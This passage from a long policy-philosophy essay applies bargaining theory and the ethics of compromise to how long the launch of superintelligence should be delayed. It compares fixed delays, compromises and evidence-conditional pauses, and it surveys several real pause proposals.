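Another candidate for the no-agreement outcome gives each view the worst result it could get from any available option. If the options include never launching, this is the same as a permanent ban and leads to an agreed delay of 5.8 years. Considering only options on the Pareto frontier, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer, leads to 10.6 years. That keeps absurd options from affecting the result, but a permanent ban is a real possibility, and excluding it nearly doubles the agreed delay. In the frontier version, no single launch date would produce both worst results, 692 years for living people and a 0.813 chance of success for humanity.

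Starting from the status quo is closer to ordinary bargaining. Each side compares the offer with what it expects to have if it walks away, so a deal measured from the status quo gives everyone a reason to sign. But the status quo is hard to predict. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that nobody fully controls when AI arrives, and that attempts to impose a pause could drive work underground, push it into the military or set off an international race. A starting point based on current trends could be out of date within months.

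Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban. That risk affects the value of a deal as well as what happens without one. In the standard example, where the alternative is immediate launch, people alive today should reject the 11-month deal if it has more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of becoming a permanent ban, because they gain too little from the deal to justify a greater risk of losing the launch altogether.

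The result of "doing nothing" depends on who is deciding, so this option is less neutral than it sounds. If a minister does nothing, companies go on developing AI and may launch it, but if the head of the only company able to launch does nothing, there is no launch. The minister's bargain would then delay the launch by 11 months and the company head's by about six years, even if both gave the two moral views equal weight and agreed about the risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest using whatever option is best on non-moral grounds. For the minister, this could be the date that helps her party win the next election, which seems strange to include in a method for respecting moral views.

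For a decision made by one person, the random dictator seems the best of these, because it treats the two views alike and does not favor either because of what companies or governments are doing. It is much less suitable for negotiations between real groups, since a side that would do better without an agreement has no reason to bargain as if a coin toss would settle the matter.

### When the alternative is a threat

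Parties can also change the disagreement point on purpose. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these commitments determine the disagreement point. A party may therefore gain by committing to something that would hurt both sides, because it expects to reach a deal and never carry out the threat.

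Suppose, for example, that the two sides would toss a coin for the launch date if they failed to agree. Before the toss, the longtermist side commits to waiting 60 years if it wins, although its ideal is 29. This makes winning worse by its own standards, because the chance of success falls from 0.962 to 0.941. But living people would expect only 343 years if they lost, instead of 692, so they would have more reason to avoid the toss. The agreed delay would rise from 10.6 years to about 12.9.

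The person-affecting side has the more believable threat. Launching immediately instead of on their ideal date would shorten living people's expected lives by only about ten months, so they would hardly mind doing it. A permanent ban would be a disaster for a longtermist, who could threaten one only by convincing the other side that they would rather lose the whole future than accept a launch in 11 months. A longtermist would gain more from a possible ban supported by people with other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, because both sides would want to avoid that danger.

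A company can strengthen its bargaining position without making an explicit threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other and consider what expectations their own actions create. A company that builds a huge data centre may only want more computing power, but its rivals will also treat the data centre as evidence of what will happen without an agreement.

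### Is an ongoing race a fair starting point?

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from agreements between self-interested people, so he needed a starting point that did not simply reward the strong. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) excludes any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. Gauthier calls this condition the "proviso" and takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that anyone taking land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier rejects both the economist James Buchanan's starting point, which is the outcome people would reach without cooperating, and the economist John Harsanyi's, which is the outcome of their threats.

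A race between AI developers is closer to Buchanan's starting point than to Harsanyi's. Most developers are probably racing because they expect others to race, not to frighten longtermists into a deal, and would continue even if no longtermist were watching. This makes the race less like blackmail, but it does not make it fair. On Gauthier's view, a developer who profits by exposing everyone else to a 20% risk of death cannot count the power to do so as a legitimate bargaining advantage.

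But whether the launch makes others worse off depends on what it is compared with. In the standard example, the average living person can expect 40 more years of life without a launch and 1,120 with an immediate one, so a defender of the race could say that launching benefits almost everyone. Yet many of the same people would be better off with a later launch. A 20-year-old whose best delay is 23 years, for example, loses a great deal if someone else launches today.

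The proviso is also less neutral between the two moral views than it appears. It forbids making anyone's situation worse, but this doesn't protect people who will never be born if humanity dies out, because they have no situation to worsen. A longtermist could reasonably object that this test of fairness leaves out the people whose interests are in dispute. Changing the test to protect possible people, though, would grant the longtermist much of what they want before bargaining begins.

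Much of the disagreement is about whether developers have a right to launch without broad consent. If they don't, as Häggström argues, then the fair starting point is no launch, and the bargain in the standard example is a delay of about 6 to 9½ years, depending on whether never launching preserves any long-run value. If developers may launch unless someone persuades them to wait, the starting point is an immediate launch and the delay is 11 months. The marketplace that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose leaves the same question open when applied to real groups, because nobody has settled who owns the decision to launch superintelligence.

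Circumstances can also pressure people into a bad deal, without any threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a fine line between giving up one's rights under threat of violence and accepting unfavourable terms because the alternative is poverty. An 80-year-old who expects to die during any long delay is in a similar position. Longtermists did not cause her ageing, but if AI development is banned unless the two sides agree, the bargain would let them take advantage of it, since she would accept almost any date she might live to see.

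### Fair agreements and agreements that last

Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on things like ideology, historical accident and unequal technology. An 11-month deal fits this description, since longtermists would accept it only because they couldn't stop an immediate launch. They would have good reason to reopen it once a change of government or a rival's success gave them more power.

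But a fair starting point does not guarantee a stable agreement either. Suppose the parties start from a permanent ban because they think nobody has the right to launch alone, and they agree to wait 5.8 years. Living people then expect 1,085 years instead of the 1,120 they would get from an immediate launch. If a developer acting on their behalf could still launch tomorrow, it would have a reason to break the agreement. Nash's theory avoids this problem by assuming that agreements are enforceable. Without enforcement, the parties may have to choose between terms that seem fair and terms that the strongest of them will keep.

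John Rawls thought that a fair agreement must first remove the bargaining advantages that build up through a society's history (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). One way to do so is to imagine people who do not know their own position. Someone who didn't know whether she ran an AI company or was dying in a hospital would have no advantage to exploit. It is harder to decide what else she should not know, because that choice would settle much of the dispute. If she knows that she is alive today but not how old she is, she will want a date close to the one that suits the average living person. If she doesn't know whether she will ever be born, she has a strong reason to worry about extinction.

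### Does this count against bargaining as a method?

A critic could conclude that the Nash solution adds very little, because the minister chooses the disagreement point and the formula only turns it into a date. With the standard death rate, she can get almost any answer between 11 months and 29 years. If she needs a moral theory to choose the starting point, it is unclear why she cannot use that theory to choose the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for social contracts. If moral rules constrain the starting point, the agreement seems to do less to justify the outcome, but without such rules the outcome may only reflect what Rawls called "threat advantage".

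Other methods, including expected value on a structural scale, do not avoid the problem entirely. In 2013, Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem and proposed choosing the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. This rule still requires deciding what counts as no gain. It gives a delay of about 7.9 years if gains are measured from the permanent ban, and 10.6 years if they are measured from what each side would get on the other's ideal date. The choice changes the delay less than it does under the Nash solution.

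The objection seems strongest against using bargaining to resolve one person's moral uncertainty. Her confidence in each view and the facts about AI do not determine the disagreement point, so her answer depends partly on a choice that neither supports. She should at least calculate the date from several disagreement points before relying on one. With a death rate of 1% a year, a minister who tried an immediate launch, a permanent ban and a coin toss as the disagreement point would get a wait of at least 11 years each time.

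In real negotiations, the agreed date does depend on what would happen without a deal, because people who can walk away get better terms, whatever the merits of their moral views. A longtermist who wants a later launch may therefore achieve more by changing what happens without a deal than by arguing for a particular date. With the standard death rate, an enforceable rule that nobody may launch without approval would change the likely bargain from 11 months to about six years, even if it made the technology no safer and changed nobody's mind about future people.

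## Is an intermediate pace a principled compromise or only the midpoint?

Two sides could arrive at a ten-year delay in different ways. Somebody might pick a point roughly halfway between their ideal dates. The two sides might bargain, each giving up something to get a better result than it expected without a deal. Or each might decide for its own reasons that ten years is about right, in which case neither has conceded much. The justification for the date differs in each case, and so do the facts that would undermine it.

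### Halfway between what?

In the standard example, the ideal delay is 8 months for people alive today and 29 years for the longtermist, so the calendar midpoint is 14.8 years. We can check how evenly this treats the two sides by scoring each from 0% (what it gets on the other's ideal date) to 100% (what it gets on its own). At the midpoint, people alive today score 57% and the longtermist scores 88%. The midpoint favors the longtermist because most of the safety gains come in the early years.

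One could also choose the midpoint in risk. The two views' ideal launch dates carry risks of 18.6% and 0.9%, and the risk falls to the halfway point, 9.8%, after only 6.8 years. Launching then favors the living by almost the same margin.

| Launch policy | Expected years for each living person | Chance that humanity gets safe superintelligence | Share of range, living people | Share of range, longtermist |
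|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the ideal dates | 906 | 0.888 | 50% | 50% |
| Midpoint in risk, 6.8 years | 1,072 | 0.896 | 89% | 56% |
| Equal shares, 10.6 years | 1,013 | 0.925 | 75% | 75% |
| Midpoint in years, 14.8 years | 938 | 0.944 | 57% | 88% |

The equal-shares date comes from a rival to the Nash solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique result. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Measured from each side's result on the other's ideal date, the launch comes when

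(E(t) − 692)/(1,121 − 692) = (L(t) − 0.813)/(0.962 − 0.813)

which happens after about 10.6 years. With two parties, this is the same as the rule Gauthier proposed in 2013.

The Nash solution gives the same date from this starting point, but the two solutions can differ. Suppose both sides learn that no pause could last more than 15 years. Under Nash's rule the delay stays at 10.6 years, because removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace that condition with another: if a change in the options lets one party get more whatever the other receives, that party should not end up with less. The 15-year limit makes the longtermist's best possible result worse, so under their solution the agreed delay drops to about 9.5 years. This seems closer to how people bargain, though it also means that a side can end up with less because it lost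 options it was never going to get.

All three fixed dates in the table beat the coin toss on both views. Bargaining theorists call this property midpoint domination, and according to *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, every standard solution has it in the simplest problems. Choosing the date halfway between the two ideals doesn't guarantee it. If safety progress were only 1% a year, one view's ideal would be an immediate launch and the other's a 79-year wait. The calendar midpoint, at about 40 years, would give the living 29% of their range, so they would prefer the coin toss. An equal-shares date of 22 years would give each side 53%.

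Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. The political philosopher Daniel Weinstock, in *Compromise and Trust*, measures each party's concessions from the option it preferred before deliberation began, which gives everyone a reason to start by asking for too much. Suppose the longtermist pretends to think other dangers to humanity are tiny, and therefore claims to want a 60-year delay. The calendar midpoint rises from 14.8 years to about 30. The equal-shares date moves too, but only to about 14.5 years, because the last decades of delay add little safety.

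Two sides that give up the same share of what they have at stake may not be making equal sacrifices. At 10.6 years, each living person has given up 108 expected years of life, and the longtermist has given up 3.8 percentage points of humanity's chance of success. Each loss is 25% of what that side had at stake, but that won't satisfy anyone who thinks one loss is far worse than the other. The solution avoids comparing the stakes, which is useful when the two sides can't agree on a common scale, but it doesn't show that the stakes are equal.

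### When the middle is the worst choice

Suppose safety research doesn't reduce the risk at launch until year 15, when a breakthrough cuts it from 20% to 2%. A seven-year pause looks like a natural compromise between launching now and waiting for the breakthrough.

| Launch policy | Expected years for each living person | Chance that humanity gets safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 80.0% |
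| After 7 years | 947 | 79.4% |
| After 15 years | 955 | 96.5% |
| Coin toss between now and 15 years | 1,038 | 88.3% |

The seven-year pause is the worst policy in the table on both views, worse even than the coin toss. At the standard death rate, about 16% of living people die during the wait, and the rest face the same 20% risk as they would have at the start.

The pause could do harm. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities may jump when it ends. If this raised the risk from 20% to 25%, the seven-year pause would leave each living person with 888 expected years.

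A middle date beats a coin toss for the longtermist roughly when the risk falls further in the first half of the period between the two views' ideal dates than in the second. It does so for the living when they lose less expected life in the first half than in the second. Early safety gains help meet both conditions. In the standard example, the living lose 183 expected years in the first half and 246 in the second, so the midpoint is better for them than the coin toss. With 1% progress, they lose about 640 years in the first half and 265 in the second, so the midpoint is worse for them. The safety gains still come slightly faster at first, but far too slowly to make up for the deaths.

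The breakthrough example is extreme because everyone knows when the breakthrough will come. Suppose instead that each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a discovery that removes all the risk. The average risk then falls by a tenth each year, as in the standard example, and the middle dates are as good as before. A planner who expects a breakthrough but has no idea when it will arrive can still defend a ten-year pause. Someone who is confident that the problem needs a generation of work would find that pause much harder to defend.

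The case for compromise also depends on the death rate. If 1% of people die each year, which is closer to the truth than the standard 2.5%, launching now still gives each living person 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting seven years gives 1,051, and waiting 15 years for the breakthrough gives 1,195. Both sides then want to wait the full 15 years, so they have nothing to compromise on. Waiting seven years would be worse for both than either launching now or waiting for the breakthrough.

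### How much of a ten-year delay is a concession?

Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, distinguish compromise from common ground. Parties find common ground when they agree on a policy without giving up anything that matters to them. In what they call a classic compromise, each side gives up something valuable, partly because of what its opponents want, but still ends up better off than under the status quo. They think politicians talk too much about common ground, which is rarely broad enough to support major legislation.

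In the standard example, both sides want the first eight months of delay. But if the death rate is 1% a year, people alive today want to wait about nine years for their own sake, so only the last year of a ten-year delay would be a concession by them. The longtermist would still give up 19 years of further delay, though those years matter fairly little. Whether a ten-year delay is a painful compromise or close to a consensus therefore depends as much on the death rate as on moral philosophy.

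Some people want ten years as their first choice, not as a concession. *AI 2040* proposes a decade on the grounds that safety work needs about that long. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, warns against confusing a moderate position with a compromise, since someone with a moderate view can refuse to compromise and someone with an extreme view can be eager to.

Gutmann and Thompson's main test for a compromise is whether it improves on the status quo. They include in the status quo what would happen if politicians did nothing, so for AI the comparison is with whatever companies would launch without government intervention. If that is an immediate launch, a ten-year delay fails the test for people now alive in the standard example, because it cuts their expected years from 1,120 to 1,023. With a 1% death rate, the same delay raises their expected years to about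 1,188 and passes.

Gutmann and Thompson also answer the complaint that compromises are incoherent. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes that favored the wealthy, which liberals wanted, and lowered the top tax rates, which conservatives wanted. No single theory of fair taxation would have produced that law, but they think it is a mistake to demand that a compromise fit one. A ten-year delay invites the same complaint, since a pure longtermist would call it reckless and it is too slow by many person-affecting calculations. Accepting the complaint would rule out almost every deal between people with different principles.

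### Is a ten-year delay like a checkerboard law?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes a stronger version of the complaint in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagines a parliament divided over abortion that settles the matter by banning it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd ones. Each side gets its way in about half the cases, yet almost everyone finds the law repellent. Dworkin calls such laws "checkerboard" statutes. He thinks that people divided about justice may compromise over which scheme to adopt, but should not adopt a scheme that combines contradictory principles.

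His explanation is political integrity, the ideal that lawmakers ought "to try to make the total set of laws morally coherent" (quoted in Marmor 2004). In *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, Marmor questions whether this ideal is worth valuing. The objection to checkerboard laws may not depend on it, though. Robert Westmoreland, in an article on Dworkin's theory, rejects the claim that only integrity condemns the unequal treatment in these laws.

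The abortion law is so objectionable because it treats two women differently for a reason that neither side believes in. A ten-year delay avoids this by setting the same launch date for everyone. Both sides can also explain why the date matters: a later launch is safer, but more of the people now alive would live to see an earlier one. The date does affect the old and the young very differently, but so would any other, including each side's ideal.

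The objection succeeds against some versions of a pause. Bostrom considers one that exempts national security work, which could move AI development from companies into the military. If the reason for pausing is that a launch might kill everyone, a launch by an army is no less dangerous than one by a company. The exemption would win the support of defence ministries but defeat the purpose of the pause. It is also worse than the abortion law in one respect, because an exempt developer could kill the people the pause was meant to protect.

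### Should a side that can win still compromise?

May's argument is more radical. He defines a moral compromise as accepting a policy that one thinks morally worse because other people disagree. He accepts that people often have pragmatic reasons to do this, such as lacking the votes, but doubts that disagreement is ever a reason in itself. To set pragmatic reasons aside, he imagines a politician who has already won. The equivalent question here is whether a convinced longtermist with a secure majority, who could impose a 29-year delay, has any reason to settle for ten years.

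He considers four possible reasons.

- **Complexity.** She might be wrong. But the compromise might be wrong too, and doubt alone does not make the middle a safer bet.
- **Respect.** She owes her opponents respect, which she can show by taking their arguments seriously and answering them without insults.
- **Accommodation.** A democratic government should include everyone, but it can include people in the deliberation without including part of each person's view in the law.
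- **Reciprocity.** Fair terms should benefit everyone who cooperates. A policy can do that even if some reasonable people reject it.

The reply to the argument from complexity is weaker for launch dates than for abortion. May himself points out that a woman either has a right to end an early pregnancy or does not. A delay can be any length, so doubt can make a somewhat longer or shorter one the best choice.

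In an example from *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* (Kappel 2018), Adele and Betty hold opposing moral views with 90% confidence. When they discover that the other is just as thoughtful and well informed, each drops to 60%. Kappel agrees with May that lower confidence does not by itself favor a policy in between, and Adele and Betty would still disagree if they had only two options. But the pace of AI development allows many options. If Adele holds the person-affecting view, Betty is a longtermist, and both weigh the two views on a structural scale, which treats the range of outcomes on each view as equally important, then at 90% confidence Adele wants to launch after 2.3 years and Betty after 24. At 60%, they want to launch after about 8 and 13 years. Lower confidence has narrowed the gap between them from about 22 years to about 5, without either of them conceding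 anything.

May would call this correction rather than compromise, because both of them now think their earlier dates were mistaken, and he seems right. When one uncertain person chooses an intermediate date, she is choosing the date she thinks best, and she can defend it without a theory of compromise.

The longtermist with the secure majority has no such doubts, but critics of May offer her other reasons to compromise. One is that real democracies fall well short of democratic ideals, so a winner should not treat an election as a full mandate. This reason is unusually strong here, because most of her voters probably voted on other issues, and they are a small fraction of the eight billion people whose lives depend on the date. Another is that compromise expresses a valuable kind of community between citizens, but this is harder to apply when most of the people affected are citizens of other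 countries.

*What does morality require when we disagree?* argues from a belief most people hold, that they have a moral reason to accept democratic decisions they disagree with. This belief can be true only if disagreement can change which policy is right, all things considered. If it can, disagreement can also give someone a reason to compromise. The paper counts compromise among the acceptable procedures, along with voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin.

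None of these arguments determines how long a compromise delay should be. Kappel distinguishes reasons for a particular compromise from reasons to compromise at all, and notes that the second kind may not single out any position. Respect for an 80-year-old who will die during the delay might persuade the longtermist to accept less than 29 years, but it doesn't determine whether she should accept 25 or 10. A bargaining solution can pick a specific length, but it doesn't give someone who has already won a reason to bargain.

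May's argument therefore refutes the view that reasonable disagreement alone obliges the winner to split the difference. It does little to weaken the case for a negotiated pause, because no longtermist has the power he imagines, and he accepts that pragmatic reasons for compromise are sometimes the weightiest moral reasons a politician has. A longtermist can think a 29-year delay is the ideal policy but still judge a ten-year delay to be better in practice, because she expects the longer one to collapse in its fifth year.

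### Deals that nobody should make

Some compromises are wrong even when necessary to keep the peace. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), applies this to agreements that establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. May makes a similar distinction. He accepts the deal before South Africa's 1994 election that guaranteed cabinet seats to every party with over 10% of the vote, because sharing power violated no basic democratic principle. He condemns the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery to spread. He writes that if abolitionists had no alternative, that would make those deals "unavoidable, not morally acceptable".

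A bounded delay is not rotten in this sense, but the means of enforcing it could be. One danger Bostrom lists is that governments might build a strong control apparatus to police a pause and move the world in a totalitarian direction. If a reliable ten-year pause required a regime that jailed people for owning computers and never gave up its powers, Margalit's test would count against the deal even if the end date were sensible. Setting an end date for the pause is not enough to prevent this, since the apparatus could outlast it.

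Someone might extend the idea to forbid ever agreeing to a known chance of killing everybody. Launching after 10.6 years still carries a 6.5% risk, or over 500 million deaths on average among eight billion people. The objection would also apply to the longtermist's own ideal, because launching after 29 years carries a 0.9% risk. Advocates of speed could answer with a prohibition of their own, against letting hundreds of millions of people die of diseases that a launch might cure. People who hold either prohibition absolutely can't bargain over dates, but neither view in the standard example includes such a prohibition.

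### Does it matter that ten is a round number?

No calculation in the standard example gives exactly ten years, and people may like the figure mainly because it is easy to remember. Thomas Schelling reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when he asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. It was no better than other places, but each could expect the other to think of it. He argued that such conspicuous options, now called focal points, also settle open negotiations. A side that retreats to ten years can plausibly stop there because the number is round, but if it tried to stop at 10.6, it would face a demand for 10.5.

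Abortion law has lines of this kind. May describes a proposal by the political theorist Colin Bird to make viability the legal limit, because neither conception nor birth could win the support of both camps. Part of the case for viability was that the two camps could agree on it more easily.

Rounding 10.6 years down to 10 gives each living person ten more expected years, while the longtermist loses 0.4 percentage points. The living person's share rises from 75% to 77%, and the longtermist's falls from 75% to 72%. An arbitrary choice between dates this close seems harmless and is worth making if it ends the argument sooner. The choice would matter much more if the risk fell suddenly, since a breakthrough in the eleventh year would make ten years a terrible time to stop.

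The bigger worry is that "no delay" and "never" are more conspicuous choices than ten years, and easier to explain and rally around than any date in between. Schelling's reasoning gives negotiators who have already accepted some delay a reason to settle on a decade, but it could just as easily lead a polarised public to one of the extremes.

Experts who recommend a date because both sides might accept it also risk misleading people. In *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics*, Devolder and Douglas examine whether the disdain bioethicists often meet when they defend compromise positions has a principled basis. A safety researcher who thinks the work will take 25 years but publicly recommends ten gives negotiators a false picture of the risk. If they then meet her halfway, they will be compromising on a number she had already lowered for the sake of compromise.

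## Can a pause that depends on evidence satisfy both sides?

A ten-year delay is too long if the system turns out to be safe and too short if it turns out to be very dangerous. The two sides could instead agree on a pause that begins or ends when specified evidence appears. On the person-affecting view, a pause with a good condition can be better than one with any fixed date, and it can be almost as safe as one with the date longtermists think best. The evidence can also settle a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but it can't settle how much danger is worth accepting.

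### Why a rule can beat a date

Suppose a system is equally likely to be one of two types. If launched today, the safer type would carry a 5% risk of killing everyone and the dangerous type an 80% risk. Safety work lowers either risk by a tenth each year, and a perfect test can tell the types apart. Everything else is as in the standard example.

| Launch policy | Expected years for each living person | Chance that humanity gets safe superintelligence |
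|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 8 years (the best date for living people) | 944 | 0.811 |
| Fixed delay of 10 years | 938 | 0.843 |
| Fixed delay of 22 years | 791 | 0.937 |
| Launch once the risk is 5% or less | 1,019 | 0.938 |

Under the rule in the last row, people launch the safer type today and the dangerous type after 26 years. Each living person gains 75 expected years compared with the best fixed date. A fixed delay would have to last 22 years to be as safe as the rule, and each living person would then lose 228 expected years. A ten-year delay does badly because it postpones a system that was already fairly safe, and the dangerous one carries a 28% risk at launch.

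### Bostrom's testing model

Real tests are imperfect, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models how to use them. The decision-makers start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the risk on the schedules Bostrom uses elsewhere, with a burst of progress once a launch-ready system exists. Researchers run a new test each time this work has cut the risk by 20% since the last test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the decision-makers update their estimate and choose whether to launch or keep waiting.

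These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They also become rare as progress slows. If the system exists today and safety progress after the burst settles at 5% a year, the first four tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years.

The next table gives the average wait under Bostrom's best policy, counted from the day the system exists. In these four schedules, safety work makes 5% progress a year before that day and after the burst ends.

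| Years until the system exists | 1% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 5.1 months | 10.5 months | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 3.9 months | 9.2 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

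In the first row, even a system with a 1% risk waits more than a year, because nobody knows yet that it is safe. A system with a 99% risk waits six times as long. The range is narrower when ordinary progress is 10% a year. For example, if the system exists today, the wait runs from 1.6 to 6.1 years.

Bostrom then compares this policy with the best that the same decision-makers could do without any tests.

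| Years until the system exists | Ordinary safety progress | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
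| 10 | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing makes present people better off in all eight cases, by 0.06% to 3.6% on Bostrom's measure. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are weak and infrequent, and adds that researchers could also learn from real tests what to work on next.

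Whether a conditional pause is cautious depends on who chose the condition. The policy in the second row is the best one for people alive today, who use good test results as a reason to launch sooner. Testing therefore shortens the average wait by two years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. A longtermist who accepted this policy in place of a fixed 6.3-year pause would lower humanity's chance of success by about a percentage point.

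### How tests settle an argument about the facts

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both count only people alive today. They agree that the system is one of the two types above, with a risk of either 5% or 80%, but the optimist gives the safer type a 90% chance and the pessimist gives it 30%. The optimist's average risk estimate is therefore 12.5% and the pessimist's is 57.5%. With the standard death rate, the optimist would launch now and the pessimist would wait almost 11 years.

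They agree to test the system as Bostrom does, so the safer type passes 95% of the time and the dangerous type 20%. Suppose it passes three tests in a row. The pessimist's confidence that it is the safer type rises to

(0.3 × 0.95³) / (0.3 × 0.95³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) ≈ 98%

and the estimated risk drops to under 7%, low enough for the pessimist to launch as well. If the system instead fails the first two tests, the optimist's confidence that it is dangerous rises from 10% to

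(0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 97%

and both of them want to wait between 13 and 14 years. Either way, a disagreement of almost 11 years shrinks to a few months or disappears.

The rule is also easy for the optimist and the pessimist to agree on in advance without changing their beliefs, because each expects it to produce the outcome they prefer. Suppose they will launch after three passes in a row and accept a long pause after two failures in a row. The optimist thinks a launch is 89% likely, and the pessimist thinks a long pause is 69% likely.

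The test results will disappoint one side. A pause that depends on evidence works only if that side still accepts the tests as fair, so both sides need to agree on the tests, the pass mark and the consequences while each still expects the results to favor it. Bostrom makes a related point, that tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### What the tests leave unsettled

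Unlike the optimist and the pessimist, a person-affecting negotiator and a longtermist may agree on all the facts and still disagree about when to launch. If a perfect test shows a 5% risk, the person-affecting negotiator wants to launch at once and the longtermist wants to wait 16 years. If it shows an 80% risk, they want to wait 14 and 42 years respectively. More testing cannot narrow these gaps, because both already know the risk. In the standard example, the person-affecting negotiator would launch at a risk of 18.6% and the longtermist at 0.9%.

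The two sides could bargain over the acceptable risk instead of the date. In the two-type example with a perfect test, a limit of 18.6% gives each living person 1,074 expected years and humanity an 88% chance of success. A limit of 0.9% gives 728 years and a 96% chance. A limit of about 4.4% would move each side 77% of the way from its worse result to its better one, giving 996 years and a 94% chance. Both sides do much better than they would with a ten-year delay, but they still have to divide the gains.

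With a death rate of 1% a year, the person-affecting limit on risk would be about 8%, so the two sides would still disagree about a system with a 5% risk.

One practical advantage of a limit on risk over a fixed date is that people who disagree about how quickly safety work will progress can still agree to launch once the risk falls to 4.4%, however long that takes. But nobody can measure the risk directly, so real proposals use other conditions instead.

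### The conditions people have proposed

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would have government AI safety institutes audit the largest models and halt development if the risk was unacceptable.

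Companies have written conditions for themselves in frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training build biological weapons. Developers can test for this by having novices act out the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing their success.

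Two proposals from late 2026 concern the speed of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to agree on "common limits" that they will not cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists a speed limit on AI that improves AI as one of five principles for legislation. He has also adopted a short waiting period at his own company.

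| Proposal | Who judges | What starts the pause | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No named body | It would apply at once | Broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Government AI safety institutes | The institutes find a large model's risk unacceptable | The institutes find the risk acceptable |
| Company safety frameworks | The developer | A model gains a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | The developer decides its safeguards are adequate |
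| OpenAI's common limits | Developers, using a shared standard | Models reach an agreed level on perplexity and other measures | Researchers reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass |

The waiting period is a hybrid, since an event starts it and the calendar ends it. During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use the new model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, which lowers the risk from 20% to 19.5% in the standard example. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Amodei proposes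 a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Six of those would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Precise conditions and relevant ones

Bostrom thinks that allowing a launch only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough. The condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, "broad scientific agreement", has this problem. It is close to what both sides want to know, but it leaves open which scientists count and how many may dissent. If nine out of ten experts thought a launch was safe, each side could claim that the condition supported its position.

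Pachocki uses a much more exact measure, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity (also called "loss") falls to about 0.68–0.7.

A limit of this kind could take effect quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the figure for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's figure in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

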